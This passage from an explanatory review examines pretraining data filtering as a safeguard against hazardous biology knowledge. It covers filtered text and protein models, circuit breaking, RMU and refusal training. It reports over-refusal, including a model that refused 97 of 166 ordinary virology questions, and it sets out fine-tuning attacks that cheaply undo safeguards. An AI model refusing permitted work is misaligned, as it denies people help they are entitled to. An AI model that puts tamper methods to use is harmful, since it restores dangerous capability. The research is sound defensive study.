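| Keywords | Both steps (weak filter) | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Both steps | Both steps | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
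| Both steps | Keywords | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

Biology performance dropped consistently across the four filtered models, which is good evidence that filtering caused the drop. The differences among the four are too small to tell which filter is best. Removing more text did not reliably reduce a model's knowledge.

General knowledge changed little. With the weak filter, MMLU accuracy fell from 45.70% to 44.74% in one set of results and from 44.92% to 44.82% in the set above. The unfiltered model's score differs by 0.78 points between the two sets, almost as much as the larger drop. The weakly filtered model's higher general average comes mostly from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. That gain probably means little, because the unfiltered model scored 47% on LAMBADA in one set and 52% in the other.

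These tests would have missed much of the damage to specialised science. When the researchers measured harmless biology separately, they used only MMLU's school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the biothreat knowledge they were trying to remove.

WMDP-Bio was also not an independent test of the filter, because the papers that supplied the filter's keywords included those used to write the benchmark's questions. The scores show that a filter can remove a subject its designers have defined with thousands of labelled papers, but they are weaker evidence that it can remove dangerous facts nobody has labelled.

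### Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on two passes through the 24,453 papers about the target subjects. This came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 updates to the model's parameters. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice changing all the parameters and twice changing only a small added set. They note that other attacks might well work better.

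All the models improved. The attack restored part of the ability the filtered models lacked, but O'Brien and colleagues report that these models remained "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered model even after two passes through the papers on which the test was based. They also report that the model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little training. The paper plots these scores as curves and gives no figure for how much of the filtered models' gap closed.

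The researchers call a filtered model tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered model after the attack. This standard is lenient because a model could regain most of what it had lost and still meet it. In the blog post about the paper, O'Brien and colleagues claim only tamper resistance, not robustness, because they do not expect a filter to withstand an unlimited amount of good training data.

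The abstract claims resistance "up to 10,000 steps", which is where the attack stopped. The experiment therefore did not find the point at which the filter's effect would disappear, though later work has tried to estimate it. The claim to beat earlier safeguards by more than a factor of ten is better supported, because earlier researchers had undone such safeguards within a few hundred steps, and often within a few dozen.

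The attack was small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor-hours, while pretraining the model took about 15,600. It used 305 million tokens, equivalent to about 0.06% of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for very little money. They think the main obstacle will be getting good data, and point out that WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

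That figure is probably too high for this particular attack. It includes writing and checking test questions, which an attacker does not need, and the papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. Precise instructions for causing harm should be much harder to collect than papers on related subjects, but an attacker might need fewer of them. The researchers say nobody yet understands how the effort of building such a dataset relates to what a model learns from it.

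A failed experiment gives another reason to be cautious about the scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that a model trained on false biology would be even harder to retrain than one that was only filtered, so they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the target papers with the facts changed and added these versions to the final stage of training. This slowed relearning slightly on the multiple-choice test. On their other tests, it tended to raise the filtered models' scores, even though the new text was designed to contain no true information about the subject. They suspect that the models had become more familiar with the language of biology and better at exploiting clues in the questions. If so, some of the improvement during the fine-tuning attack may also have come from familiarity rather than new knowledge.

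### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking starts with a model that already knows the unwanted material. The developer trains it on two kinds of text. If *h*₀ stands for the original model's activations at some layer and *h* for its activations after the new training, the aim on unwanted text is

*h* · *h*₀ ≈ 0,

which makes the new activations perpendicular to the old ones. On harmless text the aim is to keep *h* close to *h*₀. The model should then lose its thread when it reads or writes about the unwanted subject and behave normally otherwise. O'Brien and colleagues did this at six layers of the unfiltered model. They also tried a version with latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs the model's activations to draw out unwanted answers and trains the model to withhold them anyway.

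As long as nobody changed the weights, circuit breaking was about as good as filtering. Scores were somewhat lower with circuit breaking on the multiple-choice test and with filtering when the options were hidden. Circuit breaking held up better when the prompt included 16 example questions with answers. Filtering did better on average against prompts that a search algorithm had optimised to draw out correct answers. When the researchers interfered directly with the models' activations, which method held up better again depended on the test format.

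Filtering and circuit breaking clearly differed in how well they withstood fine-tuning, whether on biology papers or on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Training on the Wikipedia articles did not change the filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio, but both versions of circuit breaking quickly stopped working, so an attacker could remove that safeguard without any biology papers. Training on school mathematics had similarly weakened the refusals of the models in *Safety Pretraining*.

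This fits the wrapper account of post-training. Circuit breaking is a more ambitious method than refusal training, yet it too proved easy to undo.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them harder to attack with worked examples or by disturbing their activations, and may have helped slightly against fine-tuning.

Circuit breaking was most useful when the prompt contained the information that had been filtered out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. Without it, the filtered models were close to guessing. With it, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model, so filtering had not removed their ability to use information about the subject when given it. A real search tool would help them less, since it would also return irrelevant and misleading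 pages. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed the questions even with the summary. But after fine-tuning, none of the models resisted the same test, presumably because the fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking and the summary then supplied the facts. The researchers see the filtered models' ability to use supplied information as an advantage for a company that runs its own model, because it could give trusted scientists access to a database of the missing material and withhold it from everyone else.

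### Relearning Korean and multiplication

A smaller study from the same year, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), helps explain why a filtered model and a suppressed one can score alike and then respond so differently to training. The researchers chose Korean as the unwanted ability. They pretrained one 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone to represent a perfectly filtered model.

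They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, including on Korean text. But over up to 500 steps of training on Korean, the bilingual model recovered the language quickly, while the English-only model learned it slowly. A third model, which started from random parameters and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. So a model's outputs on a subject are a poor guide to how quickly fine-tuning will restore its knowledge, which depends more on whether its parameters ever held that knowledge.

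Lee and colleagues turned this into a method by applying unlearning to the bilingual model and then distilling it, which means training a new model from scratch on its outputs. They did the same with a 300-million-parameter model, treating multiplication and division as the unwanted abilities. The distilled models relearned the unwanted abilities much more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the models trained on filtered data. Distillation helped less when the unlearning had worked badly.

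Distilling a whole new model is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. If *θ* is the list of its parameters and *N* is random noise, the damaged copy is

*θ*′ = (1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*,

where *α* sets how much of the original to discard and *β* sets the strength of the noise. With *α* at 0 nothing changes, and with both at 1 the copy starts from scratch. More damage took more computation to repair and gave more resistance to relearning. At the strongest settings, this matched the filtered models for 60% to 80% of the computation, and the developer needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

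The distilled models in this work were trained on Korean text throughout, but to match a teacher model that had stopped producing sensible Korean. Deep Ignorance is therefore slightly inaccurate in citing the work as distillation on filtered data. The study included models trained on filtered data only for comparison. It supports filtering indirectly, by showing that a model that never acquired an ability learns it slowly, and suggests that filtering may not be the only way to get that benefit.

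The evidence comes from tiny models and from abilities that made up a large part of their training, not from a few dangerous facts in an enormous corpus. The relearning runs used at most about 8 million tokens. In a more realistic test with Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, the damaged-copy method slowed relearning of WMDP's biology and hacking questions. It also lowered MMLU scores by almost five points on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to too little distillation, which used text equal to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training data.

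### The missing comparison with refusal training

The only post-training safeguards that *Deep Ignorance* compared with filtering in its main experiment were the two versions of circuit breaking, though the paper is often summarised as showing that filtering beats post-training safeguards. The researchers chose circuit breaking because earlier comparisons had found it the most resistant to tampering. They left out TAR, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, because it takes a lot of compute, is delicate, and had done poorly in other researchers' tests. They also didn't test ordinary refusal training, which would probably have failed at least as fast as circuit breaking because it doesn't try to remove knowledge.

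It could not have done so, because the models never had the instruction tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. O'Brien and colleagues list this among the main limits of their work in the version published in 2026. Skipping the tuning saved effort and did not affect the main result, since a multiple-choice test does not require a model that can hold a conversation. But when one of these models lacks an answer, it picks a wrong one, and the score does not show whether it could have identified the question as dangerous. The tests with summaries in the prompt are mildly encouraging, because a model that can read a passage about pathogens and answer questions on it has kept much of the vocabulary it would need to recognise the subject.

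Refusal training gave a contrasting result in *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026), which trained existing chat models to refuse questions based on the same collection of biology papers. After ordinary refusal training, the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B refused nearly all WMDP-Bio questions, so its accuracy on them fell from 79.2% to 1.9%. It also became much less useful: its average on harmless MMLU questions fell from 79.7% to 47.9%, and it refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions.

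As an alternative, they put a special marker before hazardous sentences during further pretraining, then trained the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was absent. Users would get the version without the marker. This model scored 17.9% on WMDP-Bio and 74.2% on the harmless questions, and it refused 33 of the virology questions instead of 97. Typing the marker into a question did not make the model give the hazardous answers.

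Lee, Han and Yun suspected that models refuse more accurately when they can give the correct answer. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training examples from 30% to 100% and kept everything else fixed. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing hazardous questions without also refusing harmless ones, with a moderate correlation of 0.54.

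If the same holds for pretraining, a filtered model would tend to refuse too often or refuse the wrong requests. But all the models in the experiment had been pretrained on unfiltered data, and those that ended up knowing less had been taught wrong answers, which may confuse a model in ways that ignorance does not. The results of ordinary refusal training also varied widely between three runs on Qwen2.5-14B. On Phi-4, a Microsoft model of similar size, ordinary refusal training gave a combined score for safety and usefulness almost as good as with the marker (0.76 against 0.79).

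However, a wrong answer can still contain hazardous detail. Lee, Han and Yun also asked questions without multiple-choice options and had other models judge whether the replies contained practical hazardous detail. After unlearning with RMU, Qwen2.5-14B almost never refused and got 91.2% of the hazardous questions wrong, but 13.8% of its replies contained such detail, compared with 6.9% for the model trained with the marker and 3.5% for the one with ordinary refusal training. A filtered model that has never learned to refuse might have the same weakness, and multiple-choice scores would not reveal it.

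The marker method is unsuitable for open-weight models because it deliberately trains the hazardous answers into the model, and anyone who downloaded the weights could try to recover them. Its designers' threat model excludes attackers who hold the weights.

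## Removing medical text token by token, then training the model to refuse

Nobody trained the *Deep Ignorance* models to refuse, so the paper left open whether a model can learn to decline questions about a subject missing from its pretraining data. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested this in January 2026. They removed medical text from pretraining data in three ways, then trained the resulting models to refuse medical questions. When they removed individual medical tokens, the model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. When they removed whole medical documents, the model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

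### Why they chose medicine

Rathi and Radford wanted to train models of many sizes from scratch to see how the effect of filtering changes with scale. Tests of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP-Bio are of little use for this, because small models score near chance on them whatever their training data. Rathi and Radford used medicine instead, because small models do learn some of it and there are plenty of exam questions to measure it. Medicine is also closely related to biology, which a good filter should leave in the training data.

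They based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in those exams. It includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology, disease and medical genetics, but leaves out psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and non-medical biochemistry.

Medicine differs from weapons knowledge in ways that matter for the refusal results. The models had to refuse all of medicine, a broad subject with its own vocabulary. A developer worried about weapons wants a model to refuse a small part of biology and answer questions about the rest, though both parts use much the same words.

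### One sentence under three filters

Suppose a web page about a village bakery contains the sentence "The shop closed for a month while the owner took antibiotics for pneumonia." The last three words are medical.

| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | The whole sentence if the page does not count as medical, otherwise nothing from the page | Everything it reads |
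| Loss masking | The whole sentence | Everything except "antibiotics for pneumonia" |
| Token removal | "The shop closed for a month while the owner took ▢ ▢ ▢." | Everything except the blanks |

A document filter would probably keep this page because it is about a bakery, and the model would learn a little about how doctors treat pneumonia. Loss masking resembles the Reddit experiment described earlier, in which a model read toxic sentences without learning to write them. The model can still learn some medicine from the masked words, because it uses them to predict later ones. Token removal replaces every medical token with the same placeholder, so the model never reads the words.

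Rathi and Radford's token classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of documents. Their document classifier flagged only 18% of documents, and only about half of the tokens in those were medical. Filtering whole documents therefore leaves a lot of medical text in the corpus and removes a lot of other text.

Finding medical tokens is harder than finding medical documents, because there are few labelled examples to learn from. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activations of a model, in this case Google's Gemma 2 9B, into thousands of separate features. They had Claude models describe each feature and pick out the medical ones, which left about 600. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a token that already counted. The second rule catches phrases such as "insert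 the catheter", where only one word is obviously medical.

Running Gemma over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used these labels to train a classifier that needs much less. It uses two small language models, one processing text forwards and the other backwards, because the words that show that "virus" refers to computers may come later in the sentence. The classifier's F1 score on unseen web pages was 0.894.

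When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold made up for this in larger models but weakened their other abilities somewhat. The token classifier did almost as well when trained on labels for whole sentences or documents, which is useful because a ready-made set of features may not exist for a weapons-related subject.

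### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford used compute slowdown to measure how much medical ability filtering removed. They trained a filtered model with an amount of computation *F* and measured its loss on medical text. They then estimated, from unfiltered models of different sizes, the computation *B* that an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is *F*/*B*.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size trained, the model trained with token removal was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

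Developers usually increase a model's size and its training text together, so computation grows with the square of the size. A 7,000-fold slowdown then corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller, with about 22 million parameters, and a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to one with about 330 million.

The slowdown grew with model size. To see why, suppose an unfiltered model's medical loss falls with computation as *aB*^(−*p*) and a filtered model's falls as *bF*^(−*q*). Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

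*F*/*B* = (*b*/*a*)^(1/*p*) · *F*^(1 − *q*/*p*).

Rathi and Radford found that filtered models improve more slowly at medicine as computation increases, so *q* is smaller than *p*. The last exponent is therefore positive, and the slowdown rises with *F*, though it may not keep rising indefinitely. Rathi and Radford share the worry that a few missed examples might be enough for a very capable model, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats whether larger models need more extensive filtering as an open question.

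Filtering also has to begin early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through pretraining.

Part of the 7,000-fold figure may have little to do with medical facts. A model that has never been trained to predict the word "pneumonia" will give it a very low probability everywhere, which raises its loss even on sentences that require no medical knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, dealt with this problem in an experiment on removing Spanish from a bilingual model. They adjusted the overall probability of each token after training, before measuring the loss.

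The filtered models all scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, which confirms that they had very little medical knowledge. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on other subjects.

### Fluent answers to health questions

Rathi and Radford also trained their largest models to chat and gave them questions from HealthSearchQA, a set of common health queries. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. The models with token-level filtering were about ten times less likely than the unfiltered model to answer correctly, according to the paper's main text, or up to twenty times less likely, according to a caption. Their answers were also three or four times less likely to be relevant and coherent. Document filtering reduced answer quality less. All the models did about equally well on everyday requests from Alpaca.

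Many of the answers were fluent but wrong. When asked whether lung cancer can be cured, the model trained with token removal answered yes and recommended regular lung cleaning and keeping the lung out of sunlight. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the document-filtered model gave a temperature below which each typically occurs. Neither model answered that it lacked the information.

A wrong answer to a question about weapons may be a good outcome, but wrong answers are dangerous for someone asking about a real illness. A developer who filters a subject would want the model to decline instead.

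### Recognising medical text

Rathi and Radford checked whether the filtered models could still tell medical text from other text before trying to teach them to refuse. They trained a linear probe on each model's activations to classify individual tokens as medical or not. The probes did only slightly worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one, and the gap closed as the models grew.

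This is quite different from the toxicity results, where models that had read less abuse were worse at recognising it. It is also a little odd at first, since a model that has never read about pneumonia has no obvious reason to classify the word correctly.

In a second test, the researchers trained probes to distinguish neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Models with token filtering did much worse at this than the unfiltered model and the document-filtered one, but all of them were about equally good at separating either branch from non-medical text. Token filtering seems to leave a model able to recognize medical text but less able to distinguish between branches of medicine.

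Rathi and Radford ran the second test only on models with 61 million parameters, so larger models might do better. If they don't, that is a serious limitation for hazardous knowledge, because a model would need to tell questions about vaccine design from questions about making a pathogen more dangerous. Both belong to the same subject, and a filter for dangerous biology would remove text about both.

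### Training the filtered models to refuse

For the main refusal test, Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter chat models on health questions paired with a one-sentence refusal and Alpaca requests paired with a normal answer. They then gave the models new questions of both kinds and used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify which responses were refusals. They repeated the refusal training three times with different random seeds.

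| Pretraining data | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | Twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more often than ordinary requests | Nearly as often as health questions |

The model trained with token removal learned the least medicine of all the models but was the best at refusing medical questions. This contradicts the simplest version of the toxicity argument, that a model has to learn bad material to refuse it properly.

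The comparison is weaker than "twice the rate" suggests. Since no model can refuse more than 100% of questions, the unfiltered model refused at most half of them, which is a poor result for refusal training. Ordinary refusal training in *Mark, Don't Erase* made much larger chat models refuse nearly every hazardous question, so with more examples or a larger model, the unfiltered version might well have refused as often as the filtered one. The experiment shows that a model without medical knowledge can learn to refuse medical questions, but it is less convincing as evidence that lacking the knowledge helps.

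In a variant of the test, the models learned to answer health questions with a single refusal token and Alpaca requests in prose. Token removal again did much better than the unfiltered baseline, and loss masking did as well as token removal. Document filtering now did only slightly worse, and the model seldom refused Alpaca requests.

So the document-filtered model could evidently tell the two kinds of question apart, as the probes had suggested. It may have done poorly in the first test because it had trouble using that distinction when it had to write a refusal in ordinary words. Rathi and Radford don't explain why, and the reason could be particular to that model. They repeated the refusal training but apparently not the pretraining, so chance differences between pretraining runs could also have contributed.

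The failure matters because the *Deep Ignorance* filters also removed whole documents. The longest fine-tuning attack on filtered models therefore tested document removal, while the best refusal results after filtering came from token removal. A model like those in *Deep Ignorance* may not learn to refuse as well as Rathi and Radford's model with token removal did.

### Familiar and unfamiliar words

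Rathi and Radford think that refusal training gave the filtered model an easy task. Its pretraining data contained almost no medical tokens, so it only had to learn to refuse questions containing unfamiliar tokens. Toxicity is harder to recognise because insults are mostly made of ordinary words. Those words still appear in many harmless sentences in the filtered text, so the model has to recognise abuse from how they are combined.

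Their results fit this explanation fairly well. Loss masking keeps medical words in the model's input, so they are less unfamiliar to it, and it did no better than the unfiltered model. Document filtering left passing mentions of medical words in thousands of non-medical pages but removed much of the text that explained them. The words may therefore have been too familiar to stand out, while the model had too little medical knowledge to make up for it. The probe results also fit the explanation. Neurology and infectious disease are both unfamiliar to a token-filtered model, so familiarity doesn't help distinguish them.

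*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) also provides independent evidence that models represent the extent of their knowledge. It used sparse autoencoders to find directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Pushing the activations along these directions made a chat model refuse questions about familiar people or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The directions came from the base model, before any chat training. This suggests that chat training reuses an existing signal of familiarity to control when the model declines to answer.

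If the filtered model relies on the same sort of signal, it should refuse harmless questions about other subjects it has never read about and fail to refuse hazardous requests made in familiar words. Rathi and Radford tested neither prediction. Their harmless questions were very familiar, everyday requests.

#### A harmless question about an unfamiliar subject

An experiment by Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gives some idea of how the filtered model would respond to a question about a rare craft that hardly appears in its training data. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, they proposed that fine-tuning on unfamiliar questions teaches a model a default response to questions it can't answer, which it then uses for any other unfamiliar question.

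The test used Llama 2 7B and multiple-choice questions. In one version of the fine-tuning data, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but half the unfamiliar questions had the answer B and the other half C. On new questions, the less the model knew about the subject, the closer its answers came to an even split between B and C. When the answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly over all four letters, the model's answers moved towards an even split among all four instead.

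The same was true of trivia questions. A model trained to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" said it more often the less familiar a new question was. Another model saw "I don't know" equally often in training, but attached to random questions, and how often it used the phrase did not depend on familiarity.

In Rathi and Radford's refusal training, nearly all the unfamiliar examples were medical questions, and every one came with a refusal. If Kang and colleagues are right, the model learns to refuse by default on any unfamiliar subject, including the rare craft. The parallel is inexact because Kang and colleagues counted a question as unfamiliar when the model answered it badly, while the explanation for the filtered model concerns words that hardly ever appeared in its training text.

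A developer could try to fix this by adding harmless questions about unfamiliar subjects to the refusal training, with an answer such as "I don't know". The model would then have to tell unfamiliar subjects apart, and the neurology test suggests that token filtering makes this difficult.

#### A hazardous request in familiar words

The model might also make the opposite mistake and fail to refuse a health question. Before refusal training, the model with token removal answered the question about colds and Covid by describing a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C, because it had learned only the non-medical sense of the word. If every word in a health question is also common outside medicine, the model might not recognize the question as one it should refuse.

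*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) studied a similar problem, false answers, by training models to refuse 1,000 questions about subjects they barely knew and to keep answering 1,000 questions they got right. The refusals generalized to new questions about unfamiliar subjects. But on subjects they knew well, the models refused only 33% of the questions they would otherwise have answered wrong. Their activations on those questions depended on the subject, so the questions shared no pattern that could trigger a refusal.

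If a filtered model fails to refuse a hazardous request, its answer is likely to be wrong unless the prompt or a search tool supplies the facts, so the failure matters less than it would in an unfiltered model.

#### Ignorance and unwillingness

A model may decline because it doesn't know the answer or because it has learned that the request is harmful. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of closely matched prompts and found that both begin with a shared internal commitment to decline, which later becomes specific to one kind. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the directions for the two kinds partly overlap.

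This makes it plausible that a filtered model can learn to refuse by recognizing gaps in its knowledge. If so, a user could weaken its refusals by supplying the missing information, because the model might never have learned another reason to decline.

Knowing a subject doesn't guarantee accurate refusals either. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee and colleagues found that 43% of ordinary virology questions fell inside the region of a 14-billion-parameter model's activations that held 90% of the hazardous ones. After ordinary refusal training, the model was about equally likely to refuse ordinary and hazardous questions at the same position along the main direction of variation. It refused more selectively when it had also learned the hazardous answers. With longer written answers, the correlation between retained hazardous knowledge and selective refusal was 0.68, somewhat higher than in the multiple-choice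 experiment described earlier.

These results don't contradict Rathi and Radford's, because the tasks were different. Rathi and Radford's model had to refuse questions about an entire subject, and a question's unfamiliarity to the model is a good sign that it should be refused. Lee and colleagues wanted their models to refuse questions about one part of a subject and answer questions about the rest, which probably takes some knowledge of both parts.

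### Fine-tuning the missing medicine back in

Rathi and Radford also measured how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the missing knowledge. For comparison they used RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which researchers often choose as the standard post-training method in such tests. RMU starts with a model that knows the subject and trains it to reduce

‖*h*(*x*) − *cu*‖² + *α*‖*h*(*y*) − *h*₀(*y*)‖².

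Here *x* is text on the unwanted subject, *y* is harmless text, and *h* and *h*₀ are the activations of the new and the original model at a middle layer. The first term pushes the activations on unwanted text towards a random direction *u*, scaled by *c*. The second term, weighted by *α*, keeps the activations on harmless text close to those of the original model. In this experiment *x* came from biomedical papers and *y* from old books in Project Gutenberg.

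The researchers attacked each model by training it further on PubMed papers until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did, using the learning rate that got there fastest. At 1.8 billion parameters, the attack needed 1.5 times as many tokens against document filtering as against RMU, 3 times as many against loss masking and 13 times as many against token removal.

At the start of the fine-tuning attack, the model treated with RMU had a much higher loss than any of the filtered models, so an evaluation without fine-tuning would have ranked it safest. Its loss then dropped steeply within a couple of steps, whereas the loss of the filtered models fell gradually. The protection from RMU also weakened faster than the protection from filtering as the models grew.

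Document filtering's 1.5-fold advantage is modest, and much smaller than its margin over circuit breaking in *Deep Ignorance*. Two other groups have made similar comparisons. Glarou and Jaggi repeated the medical experiment with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues removed biology articles from English Wikipedia and trained a 254-million-parameter model on the rest. The table shows how many fine-tuning tokens each method withstood relative to document filtering, which is set to 1 in each experiment.

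| Method | Medicine, 1.8 billion parameters | Medicine, 1.03 billion | Biology, 254 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.67 | 1.47 (added to document filtering) | 0.15 |
| Document filtering | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss masking | 2 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Token removal | 8.7 | 2.16 | Not tested |

The three experiments favour filtering over RMU alone, although Glarou and Jaggi's result is only consistent with this, because they applied RMU only to a model they had already filtered. The size of the advantage varies a lot. On Wikipedia, RMU withstood 13 million tokens, while document filtering withstood 85 million. A stricter filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment raised the figure only to 92 million.

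Token removal had a much smaller lead over document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment. Their document filter was very strict, catching 99% of medical documents at a precision of 45%, so it left less for a token filter to improve on. Their models were also smaller, and token removal's lead tended to grow with model size, from 1.26 at 113 million parameters to 2.16 at 1.03 billion. Part of the last increase must come from the filter, which removed 20% of tokens from the largest model's data and 15% from the others'.

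An attacker needed little text to undo the filtering in any of these medical models. At 1.03 billion parameters, training on about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, brought the document-filtered model back to the unfiltered model's loss. The model trained with token removal needed about 230,000. Filtering may set larger models further back in medicine, but undoing it didn't take more text. The smallest document-filtered model, whose pretraining was about nine times shorter, had needed 130,000 tokens.

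That target is probably too easy to reach. The unfiltered model was not fine-tuned on PubMed, while the filtered models could lower their loss just by adapting to the vocabulary and style of biomedical papers. A filtered model could therefore match the unfiltered model's loss without having learned as much medicine. *Deep Ignorance* instead tested how well the attacked models answered questions, which may be one reason its filtered models were still behind after about 300 million tokens.

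Both groups also tried to improve on filtering. Every 50 steps of pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi added one step that trained the model to get worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. This took about 2% more computation and raised the largest model's resistance to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times that of document filtering alone. But on medical questions, its lead over token removal disappeared by the end of a longer attack. Shilov and colleagues kept the biology articles in the training data but let them change only a reserved set of parameters, which they deleted afterwards. This withstood 92 million tokens, as the stricter filter did, and preserved more of the neighbouring subjects, but general training took 6% more computation.

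Rathi and Radford did not attack the models they had trained to refuse. If those models refuse because medical words are unfamiliar, fine-tuning on medical papers would make the words familiar, which could remove the refusals while the fine-tuning restores the knowledge.

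## Removing viral proteins and the cost of restoring the lost ability

The fine-tuning attacks on filtered text models showed how much longer filtering lasts than other safeguards, but not whether it lasts long enough to matter. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculated the dollar cost of undoing a filter. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models trained on proteins instead of text. The filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at predicting viral proteins, but about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost ability at every model size, for at most about $80 of computing.

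### Protein language models and viral data

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists write each of the twenty standard kinds as a letter, so a protein becomes a string of text, often a few hundred letters long. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings. Training hides some of the letters, 15% in this case, and adjusts the model to make the correct ones more likely given the rest. To predict them well, the model has to learn which amino acids can replace each other and which distant parts of a chain touch when it folds.

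Scientists use AI models of proteins and DNA to estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein, or to design new proteins. Shakhnovich and Esvelt point out that the abilities that speed up work on vaccines and drugs also create risks of misuse. Developers usually publish the weights, and several have left viral data out of training as a precaution. The developers of Evo 2, a large open model of DNA, excluded pathogens of humans and other complex organisms from its training data, citing ethics and safety (Arc Institute, *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, 2025). The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed viral sequences too.

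Not every developer removes viral proteins. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained specifically on viruses. Its developers judged the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its data infect humans.

A protein model does not hold conversations, so nobody can train it to refuse requests the way a chat assistant does. These experiments therefore provide evidence about tamper resistance but not about refusal.

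An earlier study, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), had already weakened the effect of Evo 2's filter by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version on 110 viral genomes. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations in a virus the model had never seen, its score rose from chance (0.5) to 0.59, where 1 is perfect. A specialised tool scored 0.8. Nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so the study could not show how much of the lost ability had come back.

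### Five model sizes and four filters

Maiwald and colleagues filled that gap by pretraining their own models. These followed the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, and had 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million or 3 billion parameters. The full corpus had about 49.5 million protein sequences. Of the four filters, each broader one removed everything the narrower ones did, and more.

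| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| All viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect animals, plants, fungi and other complex life | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

They trained the unfiltered model and all four filtered ones at each size except 3 billion parameters, where they had the resources to train only the unfiltered model and the two with the broadest filters. They trained each of the 23 models on about 315 billion tokens.

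Filtering proteins is much easier than filtering text because each sequence is labeled with the organism it comes from. The researchers could look up which proteins were viral without relying on a classifier. The filter should therefore have missed very few of them, so if the lost ability is easy to restore, viral proteins left in the training data are probably not the reason.

### A selective loss that grows with size

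The researchers measured loss on 5,161 viral proteins and 3,000 others that they had kept out of training. They also had each model rank mutations by how well the altered protein would work, then compared its ranking with laboratory measurements. The score is a correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows how the filtered models differed from unfiltered models of the same size on viral proteins.

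| Parameters | Rise in loss, viral proteins removed | Rise in loss, close relatives removed too | Change in mutation score, viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.007 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.020 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.086 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.161 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.259 | −0.124 |

At 3 billion parameters, the broadest filter raised perplexity on viral proteins by about 30%. The changes in mutation score are statistically clear only for the two largest models. In a third test, where models predicted which distant parts of a protein touch, removing viral proteins lowered the largest model's precision by 2.8 percentage points.

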